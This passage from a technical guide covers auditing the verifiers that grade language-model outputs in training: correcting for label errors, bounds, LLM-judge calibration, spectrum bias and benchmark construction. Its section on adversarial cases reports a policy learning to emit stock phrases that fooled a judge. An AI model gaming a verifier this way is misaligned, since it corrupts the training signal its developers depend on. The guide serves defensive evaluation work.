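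Chance is unlikely to explain a large shortfall. In the earlier table with shared errors, the labels also reject 5 percent of correct outputs. If the errors were independent, the labels would be expected to reject at least 27 of the 548 accepted outputs, but they reject only 2. For this table, the formulas give a false-positive rate of −7.1 percent and a precision of 1.05, which would require 576 of the 548 accepted outputs to be correct. An auditor who trusts the 5 percent figure can conclude that the errors aren't independent.

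The corrected recall from the same table is 0.960, which looks reasonable but is further from the true 0.90 than the uncorrected 0.925. An auditor who calculated only recall would not know that the correction had made the estimate worse. The false-positive rate of 4.8 percent in the table above is also a possible value, although it is more than twice the true rate.

Rounding or cutting off an impossible value hides a sign that the correction may be wrong. In one of Sherwin's worked examples, the corrected specificity appears as 1.00, but the formula gives 1.015, which would mean that the test cleared 50.8 of 50 healthy patients. Auditors should report the value the formula gives, even if it is impossible.

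The correction also becomes unstable when almost all outputs are correct or almost none are. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are correct, labels with a 5 percent error rate mark about 59 as correct. The denominator of the recall formula is this count minus 50, or about 9. Chance can easily change the count by 7 or more, so the denominator can come close to zero. In Umemneku Chikere and colleagues' simulations, the average corrected sensitivity reached several trillion when 1 or 2 percent of patients had the disease. They found that the correction can produce impossible values when fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of cases are positive. When a successful policy gets almost all outputs correct late in training, the unstable estimate is the false-positive rate.

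### Learning how often the labels are wrong

An auditor can measure label errors by mixing in items with known answers, such as the constructed cases described earlier, among the outputs to be labelled. These items have to be as hard to label as the real outputs. If the annotators mislabel 3 percent of the known items but 5 percent of the real ones, the corrected false-positive rate in the example is 4.8 percent.

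Measuring the label error rate also takes many items. With 100 known correct outputs, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which alone adds about 3.2 points of uncertainty to a false-positive rate of 2 percent. Reducing that added uncertainty to half a point takes about 4,000 such outputs.

Repeat labelling doesn't require known answers, because the auditor can estimate two experts' accuracy from how often they agree. But the correction requires the two label error rates separately, and the agreement rate alone doesn't determine them.

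A third approach is to label a smaller random sample much more carefully, for example by having several experts solve each problem and discuss every disagreement. The auditor then compares the ordinary labels with the careful ones. If the sample contains enough accepted and rejected outputs, the auditor can measure the label error rates separately in each group, and the correction no longer has to assume independence.

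The table with shared errors shows how this works. Among accepted outputs, the labels reject none of the correct ones and accept 6 of the 8 incorrect ones. With these rates, the two equations become

x + 0.75y = 546

0.25y = 2

and give the true values, 540 and 8. For the rejected outputs, the labels reject half of the correct ones and accept 14 of the 392 incorrect ones, and the equations give 60 and 392. The difficulty is measuring the label error rate for incorrect accepted outputs when there are only 8 of them.

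The careful labels can also be wrong, and checking them would take a still better reference. Obradović (2023) acknowledges this apparent vicious circle for medical tests in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, but points out that the usual practice of treating the reference as perfect is at least as strong an assumption. Doctors also learn about a reference test from later evidence, such as autopsies. An auditor can similarly record labels that later turn out to be wrong, though this misses mistakes nobody noticed.

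### Latent class models

Latent class models, such as the Dawid-Skene model, treat the true status of each output as unknown and estimate the error rates of the labels and the verifier together. The Dawid-Skene model needs three ratings per output, which can be two expert labels and the verifier's verdict. There are then seven unknowns (the share of correct outputs and two error rates for each rater), and the eight possible combinations of ratings give seven independent frequencies to estimate them from.

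In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough to estimate both raters' error rates if they rate two populations with different shares of positive cases. In a verifier audit, the raters could be the verifier and one expert, and the populations could be a policy's outputs from the start and end of training. The six unknowns are the share of correct outputs in each population and two error rates for each rater. Each population gives three independent frequencies, so there are as many frequencies as unknowns. If both populations had the same share of correct outputs, the second would add no new information.

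The method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both populations. This is doubtful for a verifier, since the judging model mentioned in the first section accepted 32 percent of a weak model's incorrect answers and 83 percent of a strong model's. The assumption would be safer for two policies of similar strength, but their shares of correct outputs may be too similar for precise estimates.

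In their basic form, both models also assume that raters err independently, and this assumption led to the Dawid-Skene model's wrong estimates in the earlier example. Suppose that two experts in the running example make exactly the same mistakes, on 5 percent of outputs in each direction. Because they never disagree, the model estimates that both have an error rate of zero. The verifier's estimated recall is then 0.870 and its false-positive rate 0.084, the same as the uncorrected values. The model fits the data perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the problem.

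*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests a version of this approach in which one language model supplies the repeated ratings. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. The answers came from two datasets, one balanced between correct and incorrect answers and the other harder. A model that misjudged an answer once usually did so again, so ten ratings of an answer in the balanced dataset carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

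A latent class model that treated the ratings as independent underestimated the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, by a median of 0.31. The estimates were too low because the model treated consistent ratings as accurate. None of its 95 percent intervals for the false-positive rate contained the rate calculated from human labels.

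The researchers then added a parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same answer. This raises the number of ratings needed per answer from three to five. In the balanced dataset, 19 of the 21 intervals for the false-positive rate now contained the value from the human labels. But the intervals were 0.53 wide on average, too wide to distinguish a good verifier from a bad one. In simulations, the improved model still underestimated errors when the correlation was very high.

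Repeated ratings from one model are an extreme case of shared mistakes, and different experts should share fewer. The experiment also treated the human labels as true. It is still good evidence against estimating a verifier's errors from repeated judgments by a single model.

### Bounds without independence

If the auditor knows the label error rates but can't justify assuming independence, the data still limit what the verifier's true rates can be. In the running example, a 5 percent label error rate in each direction implies that 600 outputs are correct and 400 are incorrect. The labels reject 30 of the correct outputs and accept 20 of the incorrect ones, but the auditor can't tell from the audit which outputs these 50 errors affect.

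The verifier looks best if the labels wrongly reject 30 outputs that it accepted and wrongly accept 20 that it rejected. Then 30 of the 34.6 apparent false positives are label errors and 4.6 are real, so the false-positive rate is 4.6/400, or 1.2 percent. Recall is 543.4/600, or 0.91.

In the worst case, the verifier accepted all 20 outputs wrongly labelled correct and rejected all 30 wrongly labelled incorrect. Every apparent false positive is then real, and the label errors hide another 20. The false-positive rate is 54.6/400, or 13.7 percent, and recall is 493.4/600, or 0.82.

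Obradović proves that bounds calculated this way are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. Recall and the false-positive rate are also linked, because every additional false positive leaves one fewer correct output among the 548 accepted. A recall of 0.82 therefore can't occur with a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent, although each value is possible separately.

The range is wide, but it remains valid when errors are shared. For the table with shared errors, the bounds are 0 to 5.5 percent for the false-positive rate and 0.877 to 0.913 for recall. Each range contains the true value, while the correction that assumed independence gave a negative false-positive rate. The apparent recall of 0.925 lies above the upper bound, so the auditor can tell it is too high without knowing how the errors are related.

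Obradović found the same in data on BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that had been compared with laboratory PCR tests. The rapid test missed 15.4 percent of the infections that PCR found. If PCR itself misses 10 percent of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test's actual false-negative rate is between 20 and 23.9 percent, so the published figure is too low however the two tests' errors are related.

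An extra assumption can narrow the bounds. Obradović considers a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong about a case, the new test is at least as likely to make the same mistake as to be right. This is plausible for the two COVID-19 tests, because a badly placed swab can cause both to miss the virus.

The assumption that the verifier and the labels tend to wrongly agree on incorrect outputs is stronger than the assumption that their errors are related. In the table with shared errors, the errors are strongly related, but the verifier accepts only 6 of the 20 incorrect outputs that the labels accept. An auditor who assumed a tendency to wrongly agree would calculate a false-positive rate between 2.5 and 5.5 percent, but the true rate is 2 percent.

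These bounds don't include chance variation. Obradović also describes how to calculate confidence sets that do, and these are wider, especially in small audits.

### Sensitivity analysis

Auditors rarely know the label error rates exactly, so they can repeat the calculation for a range of plausible rates. This table shows the results for the running example, with and without assuming independence.

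| Label error rate in each direction | False-positive rate if errors are independent | Possible false-positive rates without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.8% | 4.1% to 11.6% |
| 4% | 3.4% | 2.7% to 12.6% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.2% to 13.7% |
| 6% | 0.5% | 0% to 14.7% |
| 7% | Impossible | 0% to 15.8% |

Suppose the auditor believes the label error rate is between 3 and 6 percent and will approve the verifier for training if its false-positive rate is below 5 percent. If the label errors are independent of the verifier's errors, the verifier passes throughout this range, so estimating the label error rate more precisely wouldn't change the decision. If they aren't independent, the false-positive rate could be as high as 14.7 percent. The auditor should therefore spend the remaining budget on checking whether the labels are wrong on the same outputs as the verifier, for example by reviewing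 a sample of outputs that both accept.

Such an analysis can go wrong if the auditor discards impossible results. In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that looks for strokes in brain scans. The reference diagnosis was based on radiologists' readings and, where available, later evidence. The system flagged 121 scans for stroke, only 2 of which had a negative reference diagnosis.

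The researchers recalculated the system's accuracy for nine combinations of reference error rates. They also drew 50,000 random combinations, in which the reference detected 92 percent of strokes on average. They discarded any draw that gave a negative number of scans in one of the four cells. They planned to report the share of draws they kept as evidence of whether the assumed rates fitted the data.

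The published counts imply that the researchers had to discard nearly all the draws. If the reference missed 8 percent of strokes independently of the AI system, about 10 of the 121 flagged scans would have had a negative reference diagnosis, not 2. The corrected counts stay positive only if the reference detects more than 98.3 percent of strokes, and fewer than one draw in a thousand meets this condition. In the remaining draws, the reference is therefore nearly perfect, which is not what the researchers had considered plausible.

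Halil and colleagues conclude that the corrected estimates were stable across all reference error rates consistent with the data. But six of their nine fixed combinations are also impossible. In the other three, the formulas give the system a sensitivity of 0.60, 0.63 or 0.73, compared with the uncorrected 0.59. Another possible explanation for the discarded draws is that the errors aren't independent. Radiologists probably rarely miss strokes that are obvious enough for the AI system to flag. An auditor who finds that most plausible error rates give impossible results should question whether the errors are independent before narrowing the range of error rates.

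### The Rogan-Gladen correction for judging models

People who use language models as judges often apply a similar formula for a different purpose. They want to know what share of a model's answers is correct, and they correct the judge's score for the judge's own errors. Rogan and Gladen introduced the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test:

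share correct = (share accepted − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the running example, the verifier accepts 54.8 percent of outputs. Putting the verifier's true error rates into the formula gives (0.548 − 0.02)/0.88, or 60 percent, which is the true share of correct outputs. This calculation uses the verifier's error rates, whereas the correction of Gart, Buck and Staquet uses the labels' error rates to calculate the verifier's.

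*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan-Gladen formula whenever a language model judges answers. The paper estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set with human labels and provides confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in those estimates. Without the correction, a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than 75 percent of the time and understates it for models that are right more often.

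Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. They show that the correction remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the answers being evaluated, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Wrong human labels undermine this advantage because they make the judge's apparent error rates depend on the share of correct answers in the calibration set.

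Suppose someone calibrates the running example's verifier on the 1,000 outputs with 5 percent label errors and obtains its apparent recall of 0.870 and false-positive rate of 0.084. The table shows the results of the Rogan-Gladen formula with these rates for three policies.

| True share of correct outputs | Share accepted by the verifier | Estimate with apparent error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 3.0% |
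| 60% | 54.8% | 59.0% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 98.2% |

For the policy used in the calibration, the formula gives 59 percent, which is the share of outputs that the labels mark correct. The formula makes the weaker policy look far worse than it is and the stronger one look better, so it exaggerates the difference between them. For the weaker policy, the uncorrected acceptance rate of 10.8 percent is much closer to the true value than the corrected 3.0 percent.

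The correction can also fail even when the human labels are right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines calibrating a judge once and using the same error rates to compare several models. If the judge's true error rates differ between those models, the formula divides the resulting error in the acceptance rate by the judge's J. When J is 0.1, an error of 1 percentage point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 10 points in the estimated accuracy.

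Fiedler found that on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On these questions, a comparison that used one calibration for both models ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration, but this requires much of the human labelling that sharing would save.

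Choi and colleagues add human error to the Rogan-Gladen setting in an appendix to their October 2026 paper. They first correct the share of answers that people mark correct. In the running example, people mark 59 percent of answers correct, so the true share is (0.59 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 60 percent. They then recover the judge's error rates with two linear equations equivalent to Gart and Buck's correction, again assuming that the judge and the human annotator err independently.

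They propose estimating the human error rates from an adjudicated set of correct and incorrect answers, and give a formula for the uncertainty this adds. In the running example, estimating the error rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs would add about as much uncertainty to the estimated share of correct outputs as the chance variation in the 1,000 ordinary labels.

Choi and colleagues haven't tested this extension on real annotators, since their experiments use multiple-choice questions and treat the answer keys as correct. They also point out that if nobody knows how reliable the annotators are, one label per output generally isn't enough to determine the true accuracy. For example, if the labels mark 59 percent of outputs correct, the true share could be 60 percent, with labels that err 5 percent of the time in each direction, or 65.6 percent, with labels that reject 10 percent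 of correct outputs and accept no incorrect ones.

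## Hard and adversarial cases in the audit set

Even perfect labels give misleading error rates if the audit set isn't a representative sample of the policy's outputs. Audit sets often aren't representative because auditors deliberately add outputs that are difficult to judge.

Auditors add hard cases because random samples contain few verifier errors. If an auditor draws 200 random outputs from the policy in the running example, the verifier will wrongly accept only 1.6 of them on average, and about one such sample in five will contain no false positives. Adding a few hundred answers of difficult kinds, such as sets and long formulas, gives the auditor many more failures to study. But error rates calculated from the enlarged set no longer describe the verifier in use.

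### Spectrum bias

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in medicine in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), which examined why many tests had disappointed doctors after promising early studies. One example was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein linked to bowel cancer. The test had looked excellent in patients with advanced cancer but was much worse at finding early cancers. Later writers used the term spectrum bias for the error in a measured rate that arises when the study's mix of easy and hard cases differs from the mix in use.

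Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, measured how large the effect can be for a dipstick test for urinary infections, using 366 adults. Among patients whose symptoms made an infection likely, the test had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.42. Among the other patients, its sensitivity was 0.56 and its specificity was 0.78.

Verifiers can reject more correct answers on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judging model without an answer key rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. Huang and colleagues found that the recall of answer checkers dropped to 0.78 on a difficult collection of mathematics problems and was lower for answers from stronger models. They explain that only stronger models solve the complex problems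 whose answers the checkers misjudge. A verifier's recall can therefore fall during training simply because the policy has learned to solve harder problems.

An audit set full of hard cases makes a verifier look worse than it is. The early medical studies had the opposite bias because they contained too many easy cases, which made the tests look too accurate.

### Reweighting by case type

Suppose a verifier has a recall of 0.98 on ordinary answers and 0.50 on hard ones. If h is the share of correct outputs that are hard, its overall recall is

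(1 − h) × 0.98 + h × 0.50

| Share of correct outputs that are hard | Recall |
|---|---|
| 5% (in use) | 0.956 |
| One in six | 0.90 |
| 50% (in the audit set) | 0.74 |

In the running example, 100 of the 600 correct outputs could be hard answers. The verifier could then accept 490 of the 500 ordinary answers and 50 of the hard ones, or 540 in total.

Reporting a recall of 0.74 suggests that the verifier rejects about a quarter of correct outputs, when in use it rejects fewer than one in twenty. The auditor can correct this by calculating recall separately for each case type and averaging the results, weighted by each type's share of outputs in use, which gives 0.956 again. This is possible only if the audit set records the type of each case and the shares in use are known.

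Enriching the set with hard answers then doesn't make the estimate of overall recall less accurate. With 600 correct outputs in the audit set, the standard error is about 0.008 whether 5 percent or 50 percent of them are hard. But the standard error for recall on hard answers drops from 0.09 to 0.03, because the auditor has 300 of them instead of 30.

The shares don't have to be exact. If the auditor knows only that between 3 and 10 percent of correct outputs are hard, recall in use is between 0.932 and 0.966, which is still far more informative than 0.74.

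An auditor estimating recall needs the share of hard cases among correct outputs, but a program that sorts a policy's outputs by type gives their share among all outputs. The two shares differ because policies get hard problems wrong more often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are hard, and 600 are correct, including 30 of the hard ones. The right share is then 30 of 600, or 5 percent, not 10 percent. The auditor can avoid this problem by weighting individual outputs. If the audit set samples hard outputs at nine times the rate of ordinary ones, each hard output should count one-ninth as much as an ordinary one. Fang and colleagues used weights for this reason in their audit of a proof verifier.

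The other mistake is to choose case types that nobody can count when the verifier is in use. A program can count answers that are sets or contain a square root, but not "answers that the verifier misjudges", since finding those requires labels.

Reweighting also assumes that the audit cases of each type resemble the cases of that type in use. If the auditor picked only the most complicated square roots, the measured recall for square roots will be too low, and reweighting by type will not correct it.

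### When the share of correct outputs changes

A different problem arises when the audit set and the policy's outputs have the same mix of easy and hard cases but different shares of correct outputs. As the first section showed, recall and the false-positive rate then stay the same, but precision changes. If q is the share of correct outputs, s the recall and f the false-positive rate,

precision = q·s / [q·s + (1 − q)·f]

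For the running example's verifier, the formula gives the earlier precision figures of 0.985 with 60 percent of outputs correct and 0.833 with 10 percent. Many audit sets contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, which would give 0.978. Each figure is correct only for a policy with that share of correct outputs. An auditor can calculate precision for any other policy by putting its share into the formula.

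Both changes can happen together. When training moves on to harder problems, fewer outputs are correct, and a larger share of the correct ones are hard cases. The auditor should then reweight recall and the false-positive rate by case type before using them in the formula.

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, also depends on the share of correct outputs. A verifier that rejects everything is right 40 percent of the time when 60 percent of outputs are correct, and 90 percent of the time when 10 percent are. Verifier benchmarks mostly report accuracy, so their scores are hard to interpret without knowing the share of correct outputs.

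### Selection by failure

The way an auditor finds hard cases can favour some verifiers over others. Suppose two verifiers each misjudge 10 percent of outputs, independently, and the audit set contains only the outputs that the first one misjudged. The first verifier then scores 0 percent and the second 90 percent, although they are equally accurate overall. A set built from the second verifier's errors would reverse the result.

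An audit set made up of both verifiers' errors treats those two equally but puts them at a disadvantage against others. Of 1,000 outputs, at least one of the two misjudges 190, and each is right on 90 of those, or 47 percent, although each is right on 90 percent of all 1,000. A third verifier that is right on only 80 percent of all outputs, and whose errors are independent of theirs, would score about 80 percent on the same set and appear far better than both.

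Selecting cases this way is legitimate if it matches how the verifier will be used. Huang and colleagues meet this condition by testing judging models on answers that *Math-Verify* hadn't accepted. Their table gives no score for *Math-Verify*, since its recall on those answers would be 0 by definition. The scores describe how well a judging model grades answers that *Math-Verify* hasn't accepted, and would be misleading for a judging model that grades every output.

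### How two benchmarks chose their hard cases

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, which has an ordinary set and a hard set for testing verifiers that compare an output with a reference answer. (A different benchmark by Li and colleagues, described earlier, has the same name.) For the ordinary set, they took questions from 41 sources and collected outputs from 22 models. People labelled the outputs, and the researchers then kept 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect output each, divided equally among four answer types (numbers, expressions, multiple choice and text).

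To build VerifyBench-Hard, researchers had 18 open models produce about 1.45 million outputs and five judging models grade them. They kept only the outputs on which the judges split three to two, and sampled 2,000 of these for people to label. Removing unsuitable cases left 1,000 outputs, of which 291 were correct and 709 incorrect.

The table shows the accuracy of several verifiers on both sets, in percent.

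| Verifier | Helped select the hard cases | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five selecting judges | Yes | 91.1 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | No | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | No | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| Math-Verify | No | 67.0 | 76.0 |

The selection rule explains much of the five judges' drop. On an output that splits them three to two, at most three of the five can be right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 60 percent. The average in the table is slightly higher, so some verdicts must have changed between the selection and the test. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b score almost the same on the ordinary set but differ by 16 points on the hard one. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference, but Qwen3-32B's verdicts helped to choose the hard cases. The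 tiny xVerify-0.5B-I scores 13 points lower than Qwen3-32B on ordinary cases but higher on hard ones.

Selection explains only part of the drop. GPT-4o was not used to choose the cases, and its score still fell by about 20 points, so many of the cases are difficult for other models too.

*Math-Verify*'s accuracy is nine points higher on the hard set than on the ordinary one, mainly because fewer outputs in the hard set are correct. Zhao and colleagues report that a checker that accepts only exact matches gets 50.6 percent accuracy on the ordinary set and 70.8 percent on the hard one, about what it would get by rejecting everything. If *Math-Verify* accepted no incorrect outputs, its accuracy would imply that its recall fell from about 0.34 on the ordinary set to about 0.18 on the hard one.

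*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VerifierBench, a set that contains only hard cases. The researchers started with more than 1.3 million outputs from 53 models. Three Qwen2.5 models judged each output, with *Math-Verify* as an extra judge for some of the mathematics, and the researchers removed every output on which the judges agreed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the rest using several prompts, and the researchers removed the outputs on which its verdicts agreed. People labelled about 5,000 of the remaining outputs, most of which were incorrect. After dropping near-duplicates among the incorrect ones, the researchers kept 2,817 cases: 1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid, such as outputs that break off or repeat endlessly.

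The three Qwen2.5 models scored between 57 and 64 percent on this set. A verifier that rejected every answer would score about 61 percent, because the main results count invalid outputs as incorrect. As with the five judges above, the low scores are partly due to how the set was selected, and they don't show that the models are useless on ordinary answers.

CompassVerifier-32B, the researchers' own model, scored highest at 90.8 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 81.1 percent. The researchers kept the test cases out of the training data, but they trained their model on outputs from the same collection and on examples based on the mistakes their annotators had found. The model did equally well on VerifyBench-Hard, which another team assembled, and that result is better evidence that it handles difficult answers well.

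CompassVerifier-32B isn't necessarily the best choice for training, though. It is about 3 points less accurate than Qwen3-32B on VerifyBench and 16 points more accurate on VerifyBench-Hard. If these scores applied to a policy's ordinary and hard outputs, Qwen3-32B would be more accurate overall as long as fewer than about 17 percent of outputs were hard. The true threshold is probably higher, because the selection of the hard set lowered Qwen3-32B's score on it. To apply this comparison, a developer would need to know how often the five judges split three to two on the policy's outputs.

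Yan et al. and Liu et al. both take the many incorrect outputs among their disputed cases as a sign that judging models tend to accept wrong answers. This is plausible, but disputed cases would also be mostly incorrect if most of the original outputs were. The false-positive rate on ordinary outputs is more direct evidence.

Hard cases also become easier as models improve. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-Mini, a newer general model, with the benchmarks' own prompts. It scored 96.3 percent on VerifyBench and 90.3 percent on VerifyBench-Hard, a drop of 6 points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. The hard set contains cases that five models disagreed on in 2025, and different cases may be hard for models now.

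### Adversarial cases

An adversarial case is an input designed to make the verifier accept it without a correct answer. Its gold label is certain as long as it contains no answer or a clearly wrong one. If the verifier accepts the input, the auditor knows it has a weakness that a policy could exploit.

The share of adversarial cases that a verifier accepts doesn't measure how often it errs in use. If the auditor pools these cases with the ordinary ones, the false-positive rate depends on how many adversarial cases the auditor wrote. In the running example, the verifier accepts 8 of 400 incorrect outputs, or 2 percent. If the auditor adds 100 adversarial cases and the verifier accepts 60 of them, the combined rate is 68 out of 500, or 13.6 percent. With 400 such cases and the same acceptance rate, it would be 31 percent.

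Reweighting can't solve this, because the share of adversarial outputs in use isn't stable. An untrained policy may almost never produce them, but training can make them common. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which the judge tended to accept outputs that began with certain stock phrases. By the end, 94 percent of the policy's outputs consisted of one such phrase.

A verifier can do well on hard but genuine answers and still be easy to fool with adversarial ones. Huang and colleagues compared two small judging models on answers that *Math-Verify* hadn't accepted. Both had a precision of 0.90, but recall was 0.86 for the model that writes out its reasoning and 0.78 for the one that gives its verdict directly. The researchers also tried simple adversarial patterns on a range of verifiers. These easily fooled all the verifiers that write out their reasoning, while those that give direct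 verdicts were much more robust, so an auditor who looked only at recall would have chosen the more vulnerable model.

No list of tricks is complete, so it is useful to report which kinds the auditor tried and which worked.

### Label errors in hard cases

The features that make an output hard for a verifier often make it hard for people too. A tired annotator may misjudge a long formula that the verifier can't match to the answer key. In other cases, the right label depends on a convention. For example, under Liu and colleagues' rules, a response is incorrect if it gives the correct multiple-choice letter followed by the text of an unrelated option, or if it has more decimal places than the key and rounds to a different value. Other auditors could reasonably rule otherwise, and verifiers that follow different rules will disagree on these cases.

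Faulty questions and answer keys also end up among the hard cases, because verifiers disagree on them. Liu and colleagues label an output invalid if its question or key is badly damaged, for example if part of the key is missing. Their main results count invalid outputs as incorrect, so even a correct answer to such a question is scored as incorrect.

Removing doubtful cases reduces the number of wrong labels but makes the set less representative. Liu and colleagues left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers whose acceptable tolerance was unclear. Yan and colleagues let annotators skip outputs they couldn't judge with confidence.

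Hard cases have more label errors, so over-representing them in the audit set distorts the measured rates in two ways. Take the verifier from the reweighting example, and suppose that annotators mislabel 1 percent of ordinary outputs and 10 percent of hard ones. These rates apply to correct and incorrect outputs alike, and the label errors are independent of the verifier's decisions. Suppose also that 60 percent of ordinary outputs and 30 percent of hard ones are correct, and that the verifier accepts 1 percent of incorrect ordinary outputs and 10 percent of incorrect hard ones.

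| Outputs | Label error rate | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 0.98 | 0.974 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.50 | 0.418 |

If half of the outputs labelled correct are hard, the audit gives a recall of 0.70. Perfect labels would give 0.74, and the true recall in use is 0.956. Reweighting the hard and ordinary answers to match their shares in use raises the audit's estimate to 0.946. The remaining error is small because hard answers make up only 5 percent of correct outputs in use. But the measured recall for hard answers is still 0.08 too low, and that figure matters most to a developer trying to improve the verifier on those answers. Extra labels are therefore more useful on the hard part of the set than on the ordinary part.

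The problem is much worse if the auditor picks hard cases by finding outputs where the verifier's verdict differs from the existing label. In the running example with independent label errors, 5 percent of all labels are wrong, but among the 111 outputs where the verdict and label differ, 47 labels (42 percent) are wrong. A perfect verifier would score only 58 percent on those 111 outputs with their original labels. Yan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues avoided this by choosing cases on which models disagreed and having people label them afterwards.

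### What to record for each item

To make these corrections, an auditor needs three pieces of information about each item besides the verdict and the label. The table gives examples.

| Source | Case type | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output from the middle of training | Whole number | Random sample |
| Policy output from the end of training | Formula with a square root | Two judging models disagreed |
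| Written by the auditor | No answer | Adversarial test |

The source shows which policy and stage of training a result applies to. The case type makes reweighting possible. The reason for inclusion should list any verifier whose verdicts influenced the selection, so that readers know which verifiers' scores it lowered. It should also give the sampling rate, such as one in ten disputed outputs, which is needed to weight individual outputs. This information is easy to record while building the set but often impossible to reconstruct later. For example, Xin could recalculate the results for mathematics checkers without the generated answers because each generated answer was tagged.

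The auditor should report the three parts of the audit set separately. The randomly sampled part gives the verifier's error rates in use. The hard part shows which kinds of answers cause errors, with a separate rate for each kind, and the adversarial part shows which tricks work. A single average over all three would change whenever the auditor added more cases to one of them.

Reporting results separately for hard cases and ordinary outputs matters most after a verifier has been repaired. Suppose a developer collects 100 outputs that the verifier misjudged, changes the verifier and tests it on them again. The old version scores 0 on this set, so the new one cannot score lower, even if the change has introduced errors on outputs that the old version judged correctly. The set contains no such outputs, so the developer also needs a fresh random sample of ordinary outputs to detect those errors.
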